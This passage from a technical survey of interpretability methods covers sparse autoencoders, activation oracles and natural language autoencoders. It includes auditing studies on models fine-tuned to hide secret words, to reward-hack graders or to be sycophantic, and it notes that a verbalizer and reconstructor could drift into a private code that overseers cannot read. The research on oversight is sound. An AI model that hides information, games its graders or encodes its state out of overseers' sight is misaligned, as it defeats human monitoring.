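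*Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) kept only the highest-variance directions at blocks 3 to 8 of GPT-2 and measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss. Perplexity rose from 47 in the intact model to 145 when 99.9% of the variance was kept, and to 3,441 when about 95% was kept. The evaluation used only 16 text samples, and errors can build up when several blocks are reduced in this way at once. GPT-2 is also an extreme case, because two of its 768 directions hold 90% of the variance after block 3.

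A reconstruction can also explain less variance yet give a lower loss. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders for four layers of Pythia-1.4B. At each layer after the first, their method fits a linear prediction from the previous selected layer and trains the autoencoder only on what this prediction misses. The resulting reconstructions had a lower fraction of variance explained (FVE) than ordinary ones, 0.78 to 0.86 against 0.82 to 0.90. But when all four layers were replaced at once, with every reconstruction computed from clean activations, the new method gave the lower loss at every setting. Its lowest loss was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the intact model. In a harder test, where each autoencoder received activations already altered by the earlier replacements, its loss was lower only at the two settings with the most active entries. The later reconstructions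 also use the earlier layers' codes, so they can draw on more entries than ordinary ones, which makes their lower loss less surprising but doesn't explain their lower FVE.

### Rate, distortion and the size of a readout

A readout with a limited number of bits has to drop something, and if researchers train it on squared error, variance decides what goes. Information theory calls the number of bits the rate and the average error the distortion. For a coordinate that follows a bell curve with variance *σ*², getting the squared error down to *D* takes at least

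*R* = ½ log₂(*σ*²/*D*) bits,

or no bits at all if *D* is at least *σ*². With many independent coordinates, the cheapest code brings all of them down to the same error and spends nothing on those whose variance is already below it.

In the 100-coordinate example, an error level of 0.1 requires 1.66 bits for each of the 99 large coordinates, or 164 bits in total. The coordinate that determines the yes/no answer gets no bits, so the reconstruction loses the answer even though its FVE is 0.90. One more bit, spent on that coordinate, would have preserved the answer.

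The format of a readout limits how many bits it can carry. A token from a vocabulary of 150,000 can carry at most log₂ 150,000, or about 17.2 bits, so a text of 500 tokens can carry at most about 8,600 bits. An activation of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can carry at most 65,536 bits. The text's maximum is therefore about 13% of the activation's.

A ceiling is a poor estimate of how much information an activation holds. An activation cannot hold more information than its prompt, and a prompt of 100 tokens from the same vocabulary holds at most 1,720 bits. Ordinary text holds far less than 17.2 bits per token because much of it is predictable. In the test by Poduval and colleagues, the intact Pythia model's loss of 2.26 corresponds to 3.3 bits per token. At that rate, 500 tokens carry about 1,600 bits.

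Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that their verbalizer cannot simply reproduce the input, because its descriptions are under 500 tokens and the training contexts are longer. This rules out copying the whole context word for word. But a description of that length can hold up to 8,600 bits, enough for about 2,600 tokens of ordinary prose, so a verbalizer that wrote in an efficient code instead of English could in principle encode a context much longer than its description.

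The rate also limits the FVE. If an activation consisted of 4,096 independent bell-curve coordinates with equal variance, a readout of *R* bits could achieve at most

FVE = 1 − 2^(−2*R*/4096).

This gives 0.95 for 8,600 bits and 0.42 for 1,600 bits. Natural language autoencoders reach 0.6 to 0.8, which suggests either that real activations have most of their variance in far fewer directions or that the descriptions carry more bits than ordinary prose.

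### What sparse autoencoders leave out

Sparse autoencoders make the loss easy to study, because subtracting the reconstruction from the activation gives the missing part as a vector. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined these error vectors in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They fitted a linear map from activations to errors and tested it on other activations. Depending on the autoencoder, the map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the errors. They infer that the dictionaries mostly fail to learn some large groups of directions, because random errors would not be predictable in this way.

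Wider dictionaries had smaller errors, mainly because the part that the linear map could predict shrank. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size across dictionaries of very different widths when the number of active entries was fixed. Choosing the entries with a slower, more thorough search reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but barely affected the unpredictable part. Wide and narrow dictionaries also tended to do badly on the same tokens.

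Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found a case where the overall score hides most of the error. Early layers write extremely large values into a few coordinates at certain tokens, which other tokens then attend to. As a result, a single direction can hold nearly all the variance in the middle layers. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs that direction almost perfectly. If *w* is the direction's share of the variance, the unexplained fraction of everything else is then

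unexplained elsewhere ≈ (1 − FVE) / (1 − *w*).

In Qwen-2.5-7B, *w* is about 99.9%. The autoencoders that Delisle and Tan trained explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained. The overall score understated the error outside that direction by a factor of about 890.

This doesn't happen with every dictionary. Delisle and Tan checked several published collections and found that the unexplained fraction outside the main direction was only 1.02 to 1.05 times the total for Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, the collections that Engels and colleagues used. It was 2.1 times the total for Gemma Scope 2 and 99 times for Qwen Scope. The Qwen figure fell to about 1.03 when they excluded the longest activations, roughly 0.8% of them. For OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, the ratio depends on the scoring method. One had a ratio of 10.9 on the original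 activations and 1.03 after rescaling each activation, as its designers had done.

The remedy is to train the autoencoder on activations without the main direction and add that direction back afterwards. In Qwen-2.5-7B, this cut the unexplained variance in the other directions by 33.9%, to about 22%. In the other models tested, the reduction was only 0.8 to 4.9%. The increase in loss from splicing the reconstruction into the model fell by up to 44%.

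The change also made the readouts more consistent. Before it, 47 of the 50 dictionary directions in GPT-2 whose removal hurt prediction most had no match when the researchers retrained the autoencoder from a different random start. Two autoencoders with nearly the same FVE could therefore give a reader very different lists of important directions. After the change, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 had a match in the affected models.

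### Noise, or something the model uses

Engels and colleagues added either the predictable or the unpredictable part of the error back to the reconstruction and repeated the splice test on Gemma 2 9B. Adding back each part recovered some of the lost performance, roughly in proportion to the part's size. Noise would not have helped, so the model uses some of what the autoencoder leaves out, including the part that wider dictionaries did not capture.

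The errors may not be unusually harmful for their size, though. Engels and colleagues report that in 2024 Wes Gurnee found that sparse autoencoder errors raised the loss more than random vectors of the same length. Two follow-ups replaced the random vectors with differences between pairs of real activations, and the effect disappeared. Models seem more sensitive to changes along the directions in which real activations differ, and the errors do about as much damage as other changes of that kind.

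Ordinary autoencoders reconstruct some information that contributes little to prediction. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders to preserve the model's output distribution instead of copying the activation. These autoencoders kept more of the model's performance with fewer dictionary entries.

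A better reconstruction score doesn't necessarily make the entries a better guide to behaviour. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) tested how well the effects of changing individual entries predict the effect of changing several together, using six sparse autoencoders at the same site in Gemma-3 1B on three tasks. Reconstruction error was only weakly correlated with mistakes about the direction of the combined effect, with correlations between −0.11 and −0.01.

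It is less clear whether the missing part contains anything a person would want to read. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers for sentiment, news topic and emotion on the 20 most informative entries of their dictionaries, before and after applying the remedy. Average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in every model, including Qwen-2.5-7B, where the remedy had recovered a third of the missing variance. But sentiment, topic and emotion are coarse properties, and the classifiers averaged over up to 64 tokens, so a recovered name or relation would hardly have affected the result.

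## Language models trained to answer questions about a state

Researchers insert an activation into a language model's prompt, add a question in ordinary words, and train the model to answer correctly. They can then ask the model new questions directly, whereas a probe needs new labelled examples for each one. The model will answer any question, including those it has no basis for answering, so much of the research is about when its answers are reliable.

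### Placing an activation in a prompt

The prompt contains a placeholder, such as a question mark, and the activation replaces that token's vector, as it does in a verbalizer's prompt. For the Dallas sentence, the prompt might be "? Which US state does this concern?", with the activation from "is" replacing the first question mark's vector.

Two methods from 2024, SelfIE (Chen and colleagues) and Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun and colleagues), do this with an unmodified model and no training. But the model has never encountered a vector from its middle layers in that position, and its replies are often useless. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) compared several readers on texts of up to 64 tokens. Each reader received only the activation at the last token and answered one question about the gist of the text and one about a detail. With states from Llama-3.1-8B,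 Patchscopes averaged 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 and SelfIE averaged 0.12. The earlier trained readers scored between 0.42 and 0.49 when they used the same Llama model to read its own states.

The method of insertion also matters. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, found that overwriting the placeholder's vector after the second layer made vectors at that position grow about 100,000-fold during training. They add the activation instead. If *r* is the reader's own vector at the placeholder and *h* the target model's activation, the new vector is

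*r*′ = *r* + ‖*r*‖ *h*/‖*h*‖.

This is the steering formula with a strength of 1 and the activation as the direction, so the reader gets the direction of *h* but not its length. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) tried greater strengths. Overall performance improved only slightly, but the score for avoiding invented details rose from 79% to 85%.

### Questions with known answers

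Training requires correct answers, but nobody can look up what an activation contains. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt got around this in LatentQA (2024) by giving a model an instruction, such as to adopt a certain personality. They recorded the model's activations during the conversation and paired the activations with questions that the instruction answers. In an example that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reproduce, a user asks the assistant to build a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics into its next response, and then asks for a thought-provoking idea. The training question is how the assistant engages the user, and the correct answer mentions paradoxes and quantum mechanics. Pan and colleagues fine-tune the reader on such pairs and leave the target model unchanged.

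The planted instruction ensures that the answer is true of the conversation, but the activation may not contain that answer. If it doesn't, training rewards a good guess. Bauer and colleagues suspect that this encourages readers to be vague or to make things up. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from the activations there. Replacing the LatentQA data with these questions raised the score on their own benchmark from 0.24 to 0.31, where 0 is chance. All their changes together raised it to 0.44.

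### The activation oracle recipe

Karvonen and colleagues wanted a reader that could answer questions very different from those it was trained on. Their activation oracles are copies of the target model fine-tuned on about a million examples of three tasks.

| Training task | Examples | Typical question | Where the correct answer comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Which tokens came before (or after) this? | The surrounding text |
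| Yes/no classification | 336,000 | Is this sentiment positive? | Labels in seven existing datasets |
| Questions about instructions | 64,000 | What is the assistant's tone? | The LatentQA instruction |

Context prediction needs no labels, so any text can supply more examples. Half of the text came from the web and half from conversations with chatbots. The oracle receives one activation or several consecutive ones and predicts a random number of neighbouring tokens. The maximum is 20 in the paper's main text but 50 in its appendix. The oracle never has to predict a token whose activation it received. Two-thirds of the classification examples supply a single activation, because an oracle given the whole sequence could often reconstruct the text and classify that instead.

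In each task, the activations come in equal shares from layers a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the target model, and the prompt includes the layer number. For the open models, training adjusts only a small set of added weights, a technique called LoRA. This takes about ten hours on one H100 GPU for Qwen3-8B. For the Claude Haiku 3.5 oracle, training adjusts all the weights, the activations come from one middle layer, and the oracle predicts only earlier tokens.

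The main tests use models that researchers fine-tuned to have a secret. The oracles were not trained on activations from any fine-tuned model. In the game of Taboo, each target model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations. When the secret was an encoded instruction in the prompt, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method 52%. The oracle also did better than those methods at identifying which gender a model had learned to assume for its user. On one of these three tasks, a method that only prompts the target model outperformed the oracle. The researchers wrote two questions for each task and used separate validation prompts to choose the better one.

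In another test, they subtracted the original model's activations from those of a copy trained to give, for example, risky financial advice. An auditing agent that read the oracle's descriptions of the difference scored about 2 out of 5, meaning it identified the topic of the fine-tuning but did not detect anything wrong with it. The best earlier activation-based method scored about the same but needed tuning for each task.

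Facts about invented people were harder to recover. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on the tastes and nationalities of 100 fictional characters, gave each model only the sentence "My name is" followed by a name, and asked the oracle about that person. Accuracy on the open models was about 14%, compared with about 5% for an untrained reader. Claude Haiku 3.5's oracle reached 35%, but it did about as well with less varied training. The fine-tuned models may not have encoded the facts firmly. They answered open questions with over 80% accuracy but did little better than chance on yes/no questions about the same facts.

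The full training mixture gave the best result for ten of twelve combinations of model and test. When two mixtures each had 400,000 examples, the one that included context prediction beat the one without it on most measures. But variety doesn't help with everything. In Zhao and colleagues' test on short texts, LatentQA scored 0.48 on Llama's states and the activation oracle scored 0.42. On states from the larger Mistral-Small-24B, LatentQA scored 0.52 and the activation oracle 0.50.

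Results also depend on which states the oracle receives. When Bauer and colleagues asked the original oracle why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack in its reasoning, it scored 1.26 out of 5 for correctness given only the last activation and 2.10 given the last 50. Qwen3-8B itself scored below 2.10 when it answered the same question from the text.

### Reading the state before anyone asks

An oracle combines reading and answering in one step, so a wrong answer doesn't show whether the reading or the answering failed. Two other designs produce a readout first, without access to the question.

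Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, force the answer through a short list of concepts. An encoder scores each activation *a* against 32,768 learned directions, keeps the 16 highest scores and turns them back into a vector:

*a*′ = *W*_emb TopK(*W*_enc *a* + *b*).

*W*_enc contains the directions, *b* is a learned offset, TopK sets all but the 16 highest scores to zero, and *W*_emb converts the remaining scores into a vector of the original size. A decoder, another fine-tuned copy of the target model, receives *a*′ and the question but never *a*. The choice of 16 concepts can carry at most about 196 bits per token, though their exact scores can carry additional information.

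The researchers first trained the encoder and decoder together on 48-token passages. The encoder read the activations at the middle 16 tokens, and the decoder had to predict the last 16. This pushed the encoder to keep information that helps predict text, whereas a sparse autoencoder keeps information that helps rebuild the activation. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained the decoder on questions about what the target model assumes about its user, such as their job or marital status. They held out gender and age for testing. With enough pretraining, the decoder matched LatentQA on these two attributes, even though LatentQA received the full activations. The decoder performed poorly when they used an ordinary sparse autoencoder's encoder instead.

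The 16-concept list loses information on harder tasks. In one test, the target model, Llama-3.1-8B, was about to give dangerous instructions in response to a disguised request, and the decoder had to identify what the model was thinking about. When the request was disguised as a dream, the decoder recognised the harmful action 50% of the time, while every other method scored below 30%. For the most complicated disguise, removing the 16-concept limit more than tripled the decoder's success rate, although it had never trained on unrestricted input. Huang and colleagues found that wording affected the results of both the decoder and direct questions to the target model, so they tried three versions of the question and kept the best for each method and disguise.

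A short list of concepts also lets a person check where an answer came from. When Llama refused harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. For 48 of 50 requests, one of the strongest concepts had a description that covers legal contexts, but it also covers full stops and references to future events, so it only weakly supports the decoder's answer. The evidence is more convincing for comparisons of decimals such as 9.11 and 9.9. The decoder mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and date-related concepts were active in over 90% of cases. Earlier research had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrects errors in such comparisons.

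Zhao and colleagues use an adapter that maps one activation to 64 soft tokens, which are vectors that take the place of words in a prompt but need not match any word in the vocabulary. A language model reconstructs the original text from these tokens. A separate model then answers questions using only the reconstructed text, so if an answer lacks a fact, a person can check whether the text already lacked it.

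After ordinary training, this inverter scored 0.46 on Llama's states, slightly below LatentQA's 0.48. The researchers then sampled eight reconstructions per activation and trained the inverter to prefer the better ones, judged by whether they preserved the gist, details, names and numbers. After four rounds it scored 0.61, and a version built on the smaller Qwen3-4B scored 0.62. The same judge model gave the training rewards and the test scores, so some of the gain may be specific to that judge. On clinical summaries, with a different judge, the inverter still invented patient names far less often than readers trained on questions. But the reconstructions became more repetitive. The share in which at least half of the four-token sequences were repeats rose from under 1% to 28% for Llama and 56% for Mistral.

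### What a question leaves out and what it adds

The question determines what information the answer gives. A yes/no answer can carry at most one bit, and asking which state Dallas is in won't reveal whether the activation also represents Austin. The researcher also has to think of the right question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a conversation in which Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. Their verbalizer, which takes no question, mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and they doubt anyone would have thought to ask about it.

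An oracle can fail to report what it has extracted even when asked the right question. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested four oracles on Taboo with 20 possible words. When the oracles answered freely, they named the secret word 22 to 43% of the time, but the word to which they gave the highest probability among the 20 was correct 53 to 65% of the time. Nearly all the wrong free answers named none of the 20 words. The oracles instead wrote words such as "secret" or "password", often taken from the question itself.

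Training data also limit what an oracle can usefully answer. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) trained two oracles with the same recipe on different data. The second dataset raised the score for detecting reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how it is graded, from 0.81 to 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It lowered the scores on the other four tests, and the average fell from 0.85 to 0.82. Too much training on one task can also stop an oracle from answering questions. After two or three million examples of predicting earlier tokens, followed by question training, some of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' oracles tried to reproduce the preceding text in one test instead of answering the question.

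A question can also suggest its own answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings raised or lowered their oracles' scores by about 10%. In one case, the question changed from why the assistant had given an answer to whether it had done so out of ethical concern. The oracles also confidently invented explanations. When asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, one gave an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers find such inventions harder to recognise than a verbalizer's, because an oracle can build a plausible story around the question. Their oracles learned to answer questions from the LatentQA data alone, which probably made both problems worse.

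Some of this bias is easy to correct. Oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" whatever the question. On a test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, Bauer and colleagues found that the original oracle was right only 50% of the time. When they ranked the cases by how much more probable "Yes" was than "No", it scored 0.83, where guessing would score 0.5. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks whether a model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment, repeats the question with the options reversed, and averages the results. This offsets a preference for the last option, but doesn't correct for a suggestion in the question itself.

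### Whether an oracle's confidence means anything

Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often give an answer even when they have little information to base it on. Torrielli and colleagues tested five ways of estimating confidence. They tested each oracle on 20 secret words, with 100 prompts to the target model and three wordings of the question for each word, which makes 6,000 cases per method. The target model never writes the secret word, and an oracle without the activations would get the same input for all 20 words, so such an oracle could be right at most 5% of the time.

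In the table, calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Separation is the chance that a correct answer gets higher confidence than an incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The ranges cover the four oracles.

| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing the 20 candidate words | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |
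| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Probability of the written answer | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| A number from 0 to 100 written by the oracle | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |

The oracles' written confidence scores are not a useful guide to whether an answer is right. The oracle for Gemma-2-9B wrote 100 almost every time, and the one for Qwen3.6-27B wrote higher scores, on average, when it was wrong. Comparing candidate answers works best, and the more confident half of those answers was right at least 90% of the time. But an auditor looking for an unknown secret has no list of candidates, so the most reliable guide is agreement among repeated answers. When Bauer and colleagues kept only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed, accuracy on the same game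 rose from 47% to 94%, but only 19% of the cases remained.

These figures come from single words with a definite right answer, and they vary by layer. The Qwen3.6-27B oracle was right 41% of the time with activations from three-quarters of the way through the target model, but 6% of the time with activations from halfway through. Agreement also can't be used to detect errors that the oracle makes consistently.

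### Blind spots

Training can produce such an error. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) tested whether training an oracle on a particular model's activations makes it better at reading that model. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. Some copies gave hints and others refused to talk about the word. The researchers then trained one oracle on the original model's activations and one on each copy's, using the same questions and answers for every oracle.

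The oracle for the original model recovered the exact word 94% of the time on copies that gave hints and had been trained only on the game. Oracles trained on a copy with a different secret word did so 71% of the time, and those trained on a copy with the same word only 35%. The 94% is far above the results of the other Taboo studies, perhaps because the activations came from the model's own replies, which often contained hints. When the copies refused to talk, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

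The failure is specific to the word hidden by the model the oracle was trained on. When a target model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on the leaf model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the moon oracle did the reverse. The information still reaches the oracle. Bersia and Gaintseva trained linear probes on the oracle's own activations at layer 33, and these identified the hidden word far more often than chance. Undoing the changes that training had made to layers 18 to 23 of the oracle restored the probability of the correct word more than undoing the changes to other layers. A plausible explanation is that the oracle learns to ignore a word present in every training example, because it doesn't help distinguish one answer from another.

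The evidence comes from one model family and five words. According to the paper's appendix, these oracles also received the activations at their own layer 18, much later than in the original recipe, which could affect the result. Oracles are usually trained on the original model and then used to read its fine-tuned copies, which avoids the problem if the original doesn't have the secret. An auditor who has only the suspect model can't do this, and repeated sampling may return the same wrong word each time.

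## Autoencoders whose code is ordinary text

Unlike an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no questions with known answers, because the activation serves as the correct answer. The verbalizer's description scores higher when the reconstructor's copy is closer to the original activation. But this rewards any text that leads to a good copy, including false or unreadable text.

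### From activation to text and back

Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes it as three copies of one language model. One copy, the target model, stays unchanged and supplies the activations. Training turns the other two into the verbalizer and the reconstructor.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the activation *h* from a single layer, two-thirds of the way through the target model in their main experiments on Claude. They scale it to length 1, multiply it by a constant *α*, and put it into the verbalizer's prompt in place of one token's vector. The rest of the prompt is a fixed instruction to write four or five snippets of text that describe the vector.

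The verbalizer is sensitive to *α*. In the open models, the best value makes the inserted vector much longer than an ordinary token's vector. The researchers suspect that a long vector passes through the verbalizer's early layers almost unchanged and so reaches later layers that can interpret it. As a rule of thumb, they set *α* to the 75th percentile of activation lengths at the chosen layer.

The verbalizer then writes its description one token at a time, sampling each token from the probabilities it computes, so two descriptions of the same activation will differ. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had read the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". For the activation at the line break, the verbalizer wrote five short paragraphs about playful verse that repeatedly named "rabbit" as the likely rhyme. They also quoted a line about a white jacket, though the prompt contained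 no such line.

The reconstructor receives only this text. It has the target model's architecture but stops at the layer that *h* came from. It reads the description inside a fixed prompt, which presents it as a summary of some text, and computes its own activation *a* at the prompt's last token. The reconstruction is

*ĥ* = *W a* + *b*,

where training sets the matrix *W* and the vector *b*. As Šekrst and Geld point out, *a* is the state of a model that has just read a description, which is not the state anyone wants to recover. This last step, known as an affine map, converts one into the other.

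### How the two models learn

Both models train on the same error. If *z* is a description and AR(*z*) the reconstruction from it, the loss is

*L* = average of ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²,

taken over activations from a large collection of text and over the descriptions that the verbalizer writes for them.

Training the reconstructor is ordinary regression. The descriptions are the inputs, the original activations are the targets, and each step adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the squared error.

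The verbalizer needs a different method, because its weights affect the error only through the words it happens to choose, and a discrete choice of words has no gradient. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and becomes more likely to repeat what earns a reward. The reward for a description is its negative error, *r* = −‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖². For their open models they use an algorithm called GRPO, which has the verbalizer write several descriptions of the same activation and compares them:

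advantage of description *i* = (*r*ᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose four descriptions of the same activation give errors of 0.30, 0.34, 0.36 and 0.40. The mean is 0.35, so the first two have positive advantages and their wording becomes more probable, while the wording of the other two becomes less probable. Comparing within a group matters because some activations are harder to describe than others, so an error of 0.35 could be good for one activation and poor for another.

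Each training step draws a batch of activations, has the verbalizer describe them, and then updates both models. Within a step, the reward is computed with the reconstructor held fixed. Over thousands of steps, though, the two models adapt to each other and could develop a private code.

The researchers use the negative logarithm of the error as the reward. They introduced the logarithm to limit the influence of a few extremely long activations in Gemma-3-27B, but it was no longer needed for that once they scaled every activation to length 1. In informal experiments, training without the logarithm was slower but produced better-written descriptions at the same reconstruction score.

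### Why the descriptions are readable

The loss contains no term for readability or truth, so the verbalizer could in principle write nonsense that the reconstructor has learned to decode, and the loss would be just as low. Something close to this happened in early experiments, where some runs degenerated into garbled text even as the fraction of variance explained (FVE) went up.

Those runs lacked a warm start, a round of ordinary training before the reinforcement learning. Without one, the verbalizer first writes nonsense, and the reconstructor has nothing useful to learn from. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore cut off texts at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarize each one. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. The warm start alone gave an FVE of 0.3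 to 0.4.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also subtract a penalty from the reward when the verbalizer drifts from its starting point:

*β* · KL(current verbalizer ‖ verbalizer after the warm start).

The KL divergence compares the verbalizer's current probabilities with those after the warm start, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty for differences. A garbled string has a very low probability under the warm-started verbalizer, so writing one incurs a large penalty even if it improves the reconstruction. The penalty slows the drift, but writing quality still fell steadily during training.

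The warm start also shapes the content of the descriptions. The researchers asked Claude for the four or five features a language model would use to predict the next words, and for what it "must be 'thinking about'" where the text ends. They admit that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. The descriptions kept Claude's format of short paragraphs with headings throughout training. They also describe what the model expects because Claude's summaries did, so even when a description mentions an expected rhyme, only the rhyme itself may come from the activation.

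### Other versions of the idea

Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed a similar design in 2023 and called it a Consistency Lens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues credit it in their acknowledgements. Chalnev independently developed nearly the same method and described it in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, an interim report on Qwen3-8B.

Chalnev's verbalizer adds the activation at an early layer, as activation oracles do, and writes up to 128 tokens. His reconstructor takes a weighted average of its activations across the description instead of using only the last one. His warm start uses about 50,000 examples of two oracle tasks, answering questions about behaviour and predicting neighbouring tokens, rather than summaries. He then trains with reinforcement learning, using four descriptions per activation and cosine similarity as the reward.

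The reconstructions reached a cosine of about 0.8, which is not the same as an FVE of 0.8. If all vectors have length 1, a cosine of 0.8 means a squared error of 2 − 1.6 = 0.4. The FVE is then 0.60 if the average activation is zero, and 0.38 if the average activation has length 0.6.

To check whether descriptions were specific, Chalnev described 1,000 activations, rebuilt each one from its text, and looked for the closest original. The closest original was the correct one 95.7% of the time. He took this as a sign that the round trip from activation to text and back works, not as evidence that the descriptions are good. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls this result the earliest evidence that this kind of training produces text that identifies activations without describing them.

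Many of the descriptions were guesses about the surrounding text. For a word problem where Alice gives apples to Bob, one description kept the structure but had Sarah giving away marbles. Chalnev suspects that training reinforces whatever the verbalizer does at the start, because the reconstructor learns to work from that kind of output, whether guesses at the text or descriptions. Anthropic's experience fits this, since the style of Claude's summaries survived training, but nobody has compared the two warm starts on the same model.

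The verbalizer failed more clearly on arithmetic. Chalnev gave the target model expressions such as "4 * 7 =" and had the verbalizer describe the next activation. It mostly wrote numbers like 5, 10, 12 or 15, whatever the answer. On problems of medium difficulty, a linear probe on activations from the same position identified the first digit of the answer every time, so the activations contained that information in an easily usable form but the verbalizer did not report it. Kantamneni, one of the researchers behind Anthropic's version, has also written that NLAs struggle with numbers.

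### Results and cost

Anthropic's NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. Each doubling of the number of training steps raised the score by about the same amount. Others report similar figures for open models. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, kitft's *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av* reports 0.752 for Qwen2.5-7B on the kind of text used in training. ceselder's *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)* reports a rise from 0.53 to about 0.78 in 800 steps of reinforcement learning.

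Such figures are hard to compare. According to the notes for another community model, *nanoNLA gemma4 rl*, a different baseline would raise its FVE by about ten percentage points. The notes also give an uncertainty of about five points, because the test used only 20 prompts.

A higher FVE matters little unless the descriptions also become more informative. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with five tests where they could predict what an activation should contain. Some concern facts about the user that one can infer from a conversation, such as gender or occupation. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes another of these tests, which uses a list of about 30 multiple-choice questions with one option marked in each. The description should show whether the marked options are correct.

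Scores on all five tests improved during training for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but some of the gains were small. On a classification test, the Opus 4.6 verbalizer went from 83% to 86%, so it had reached nearly all of its final performance after the warm start. The researchers suggest that the missing information may be absent from the activation or hard to put into words, or that the test may be noisy. They also note that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all five tests. The tests can therefore compare verbalizers, but they don't show that reading activations was necessary.

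Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than the two Haiku models throughout training and still did best on four of the five tests. The target models differ in too many ways for this to prove much, but it does mean we can't use FVE to rank readouts of different models.

Training an NLA takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours, and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. An activation oracle for Qwen3-8B, a model less than a third the size, takes about ten GPU-hours to train. Running an NLA also takes a lot of compute, since it writes around 500 tokens for each activation. Reading every position of a 10,000-token transcript would require generating five million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read much longer transcripts this way.

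Auditors may be able to avoid retraining an NLA for every new version of a model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an NLA trained on an original model loses little FVE on lightly fine-tuned copies. *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested four verbalizers on copies of their target models, each trained to hide the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". Without further training, the verbalizers named the hidden word in their descriptions at 14 to 27% of token positions. Where a model's three copies had read identical text, the descriptions named the copy's own word at 12 to 25% of positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%.

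### What a single activation misses

The standard NLA reads one vector, from one layer and one token position, so it may miss information at other layers or earlier in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw this with a Claude Haiku 3.5 variant trained to exploit flaws in the model that graded it. The text from an NLA for a layer just before the middle mentioned those flaws as a general phenomenon, while the text from one for a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned only particular habits that resulted from them.

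Bazzani and Mossing tested several remedies on Qwen3-8B. Mossing also worked on the original method. Their baseline was trained to read layer 24 of 36, but it sometimes did better with activations from earlier layers, which it had never been trained on. For six copies of the model that each had a secret word, such as "snow" or "ship", it named the word more reliably when given an early layer's activation. It also had more success with a concept that the researchers had injected at layer 12 when it read layer 12 or 18 instead of layer 24.

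Their first change gives the verbalizer the activations of layers 8 through 35 at the chosen position. The reconstructor still rebuilds only layer 24, because rebuilding more layers brought no clear benefit. The verbalizer's extra input helped with the six secret words and the injected concepts, and it did about as well as the baseline or better on the other tests.

To include earlier positions, they add one more vector, a weighted average of everything before the current token *t*:

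*z* = Σ *w*ₛ *V h*ₛ, with *w*ₛ proportional to exp(*τ* · cos(*h*ₜ, *K h*ₛ)).

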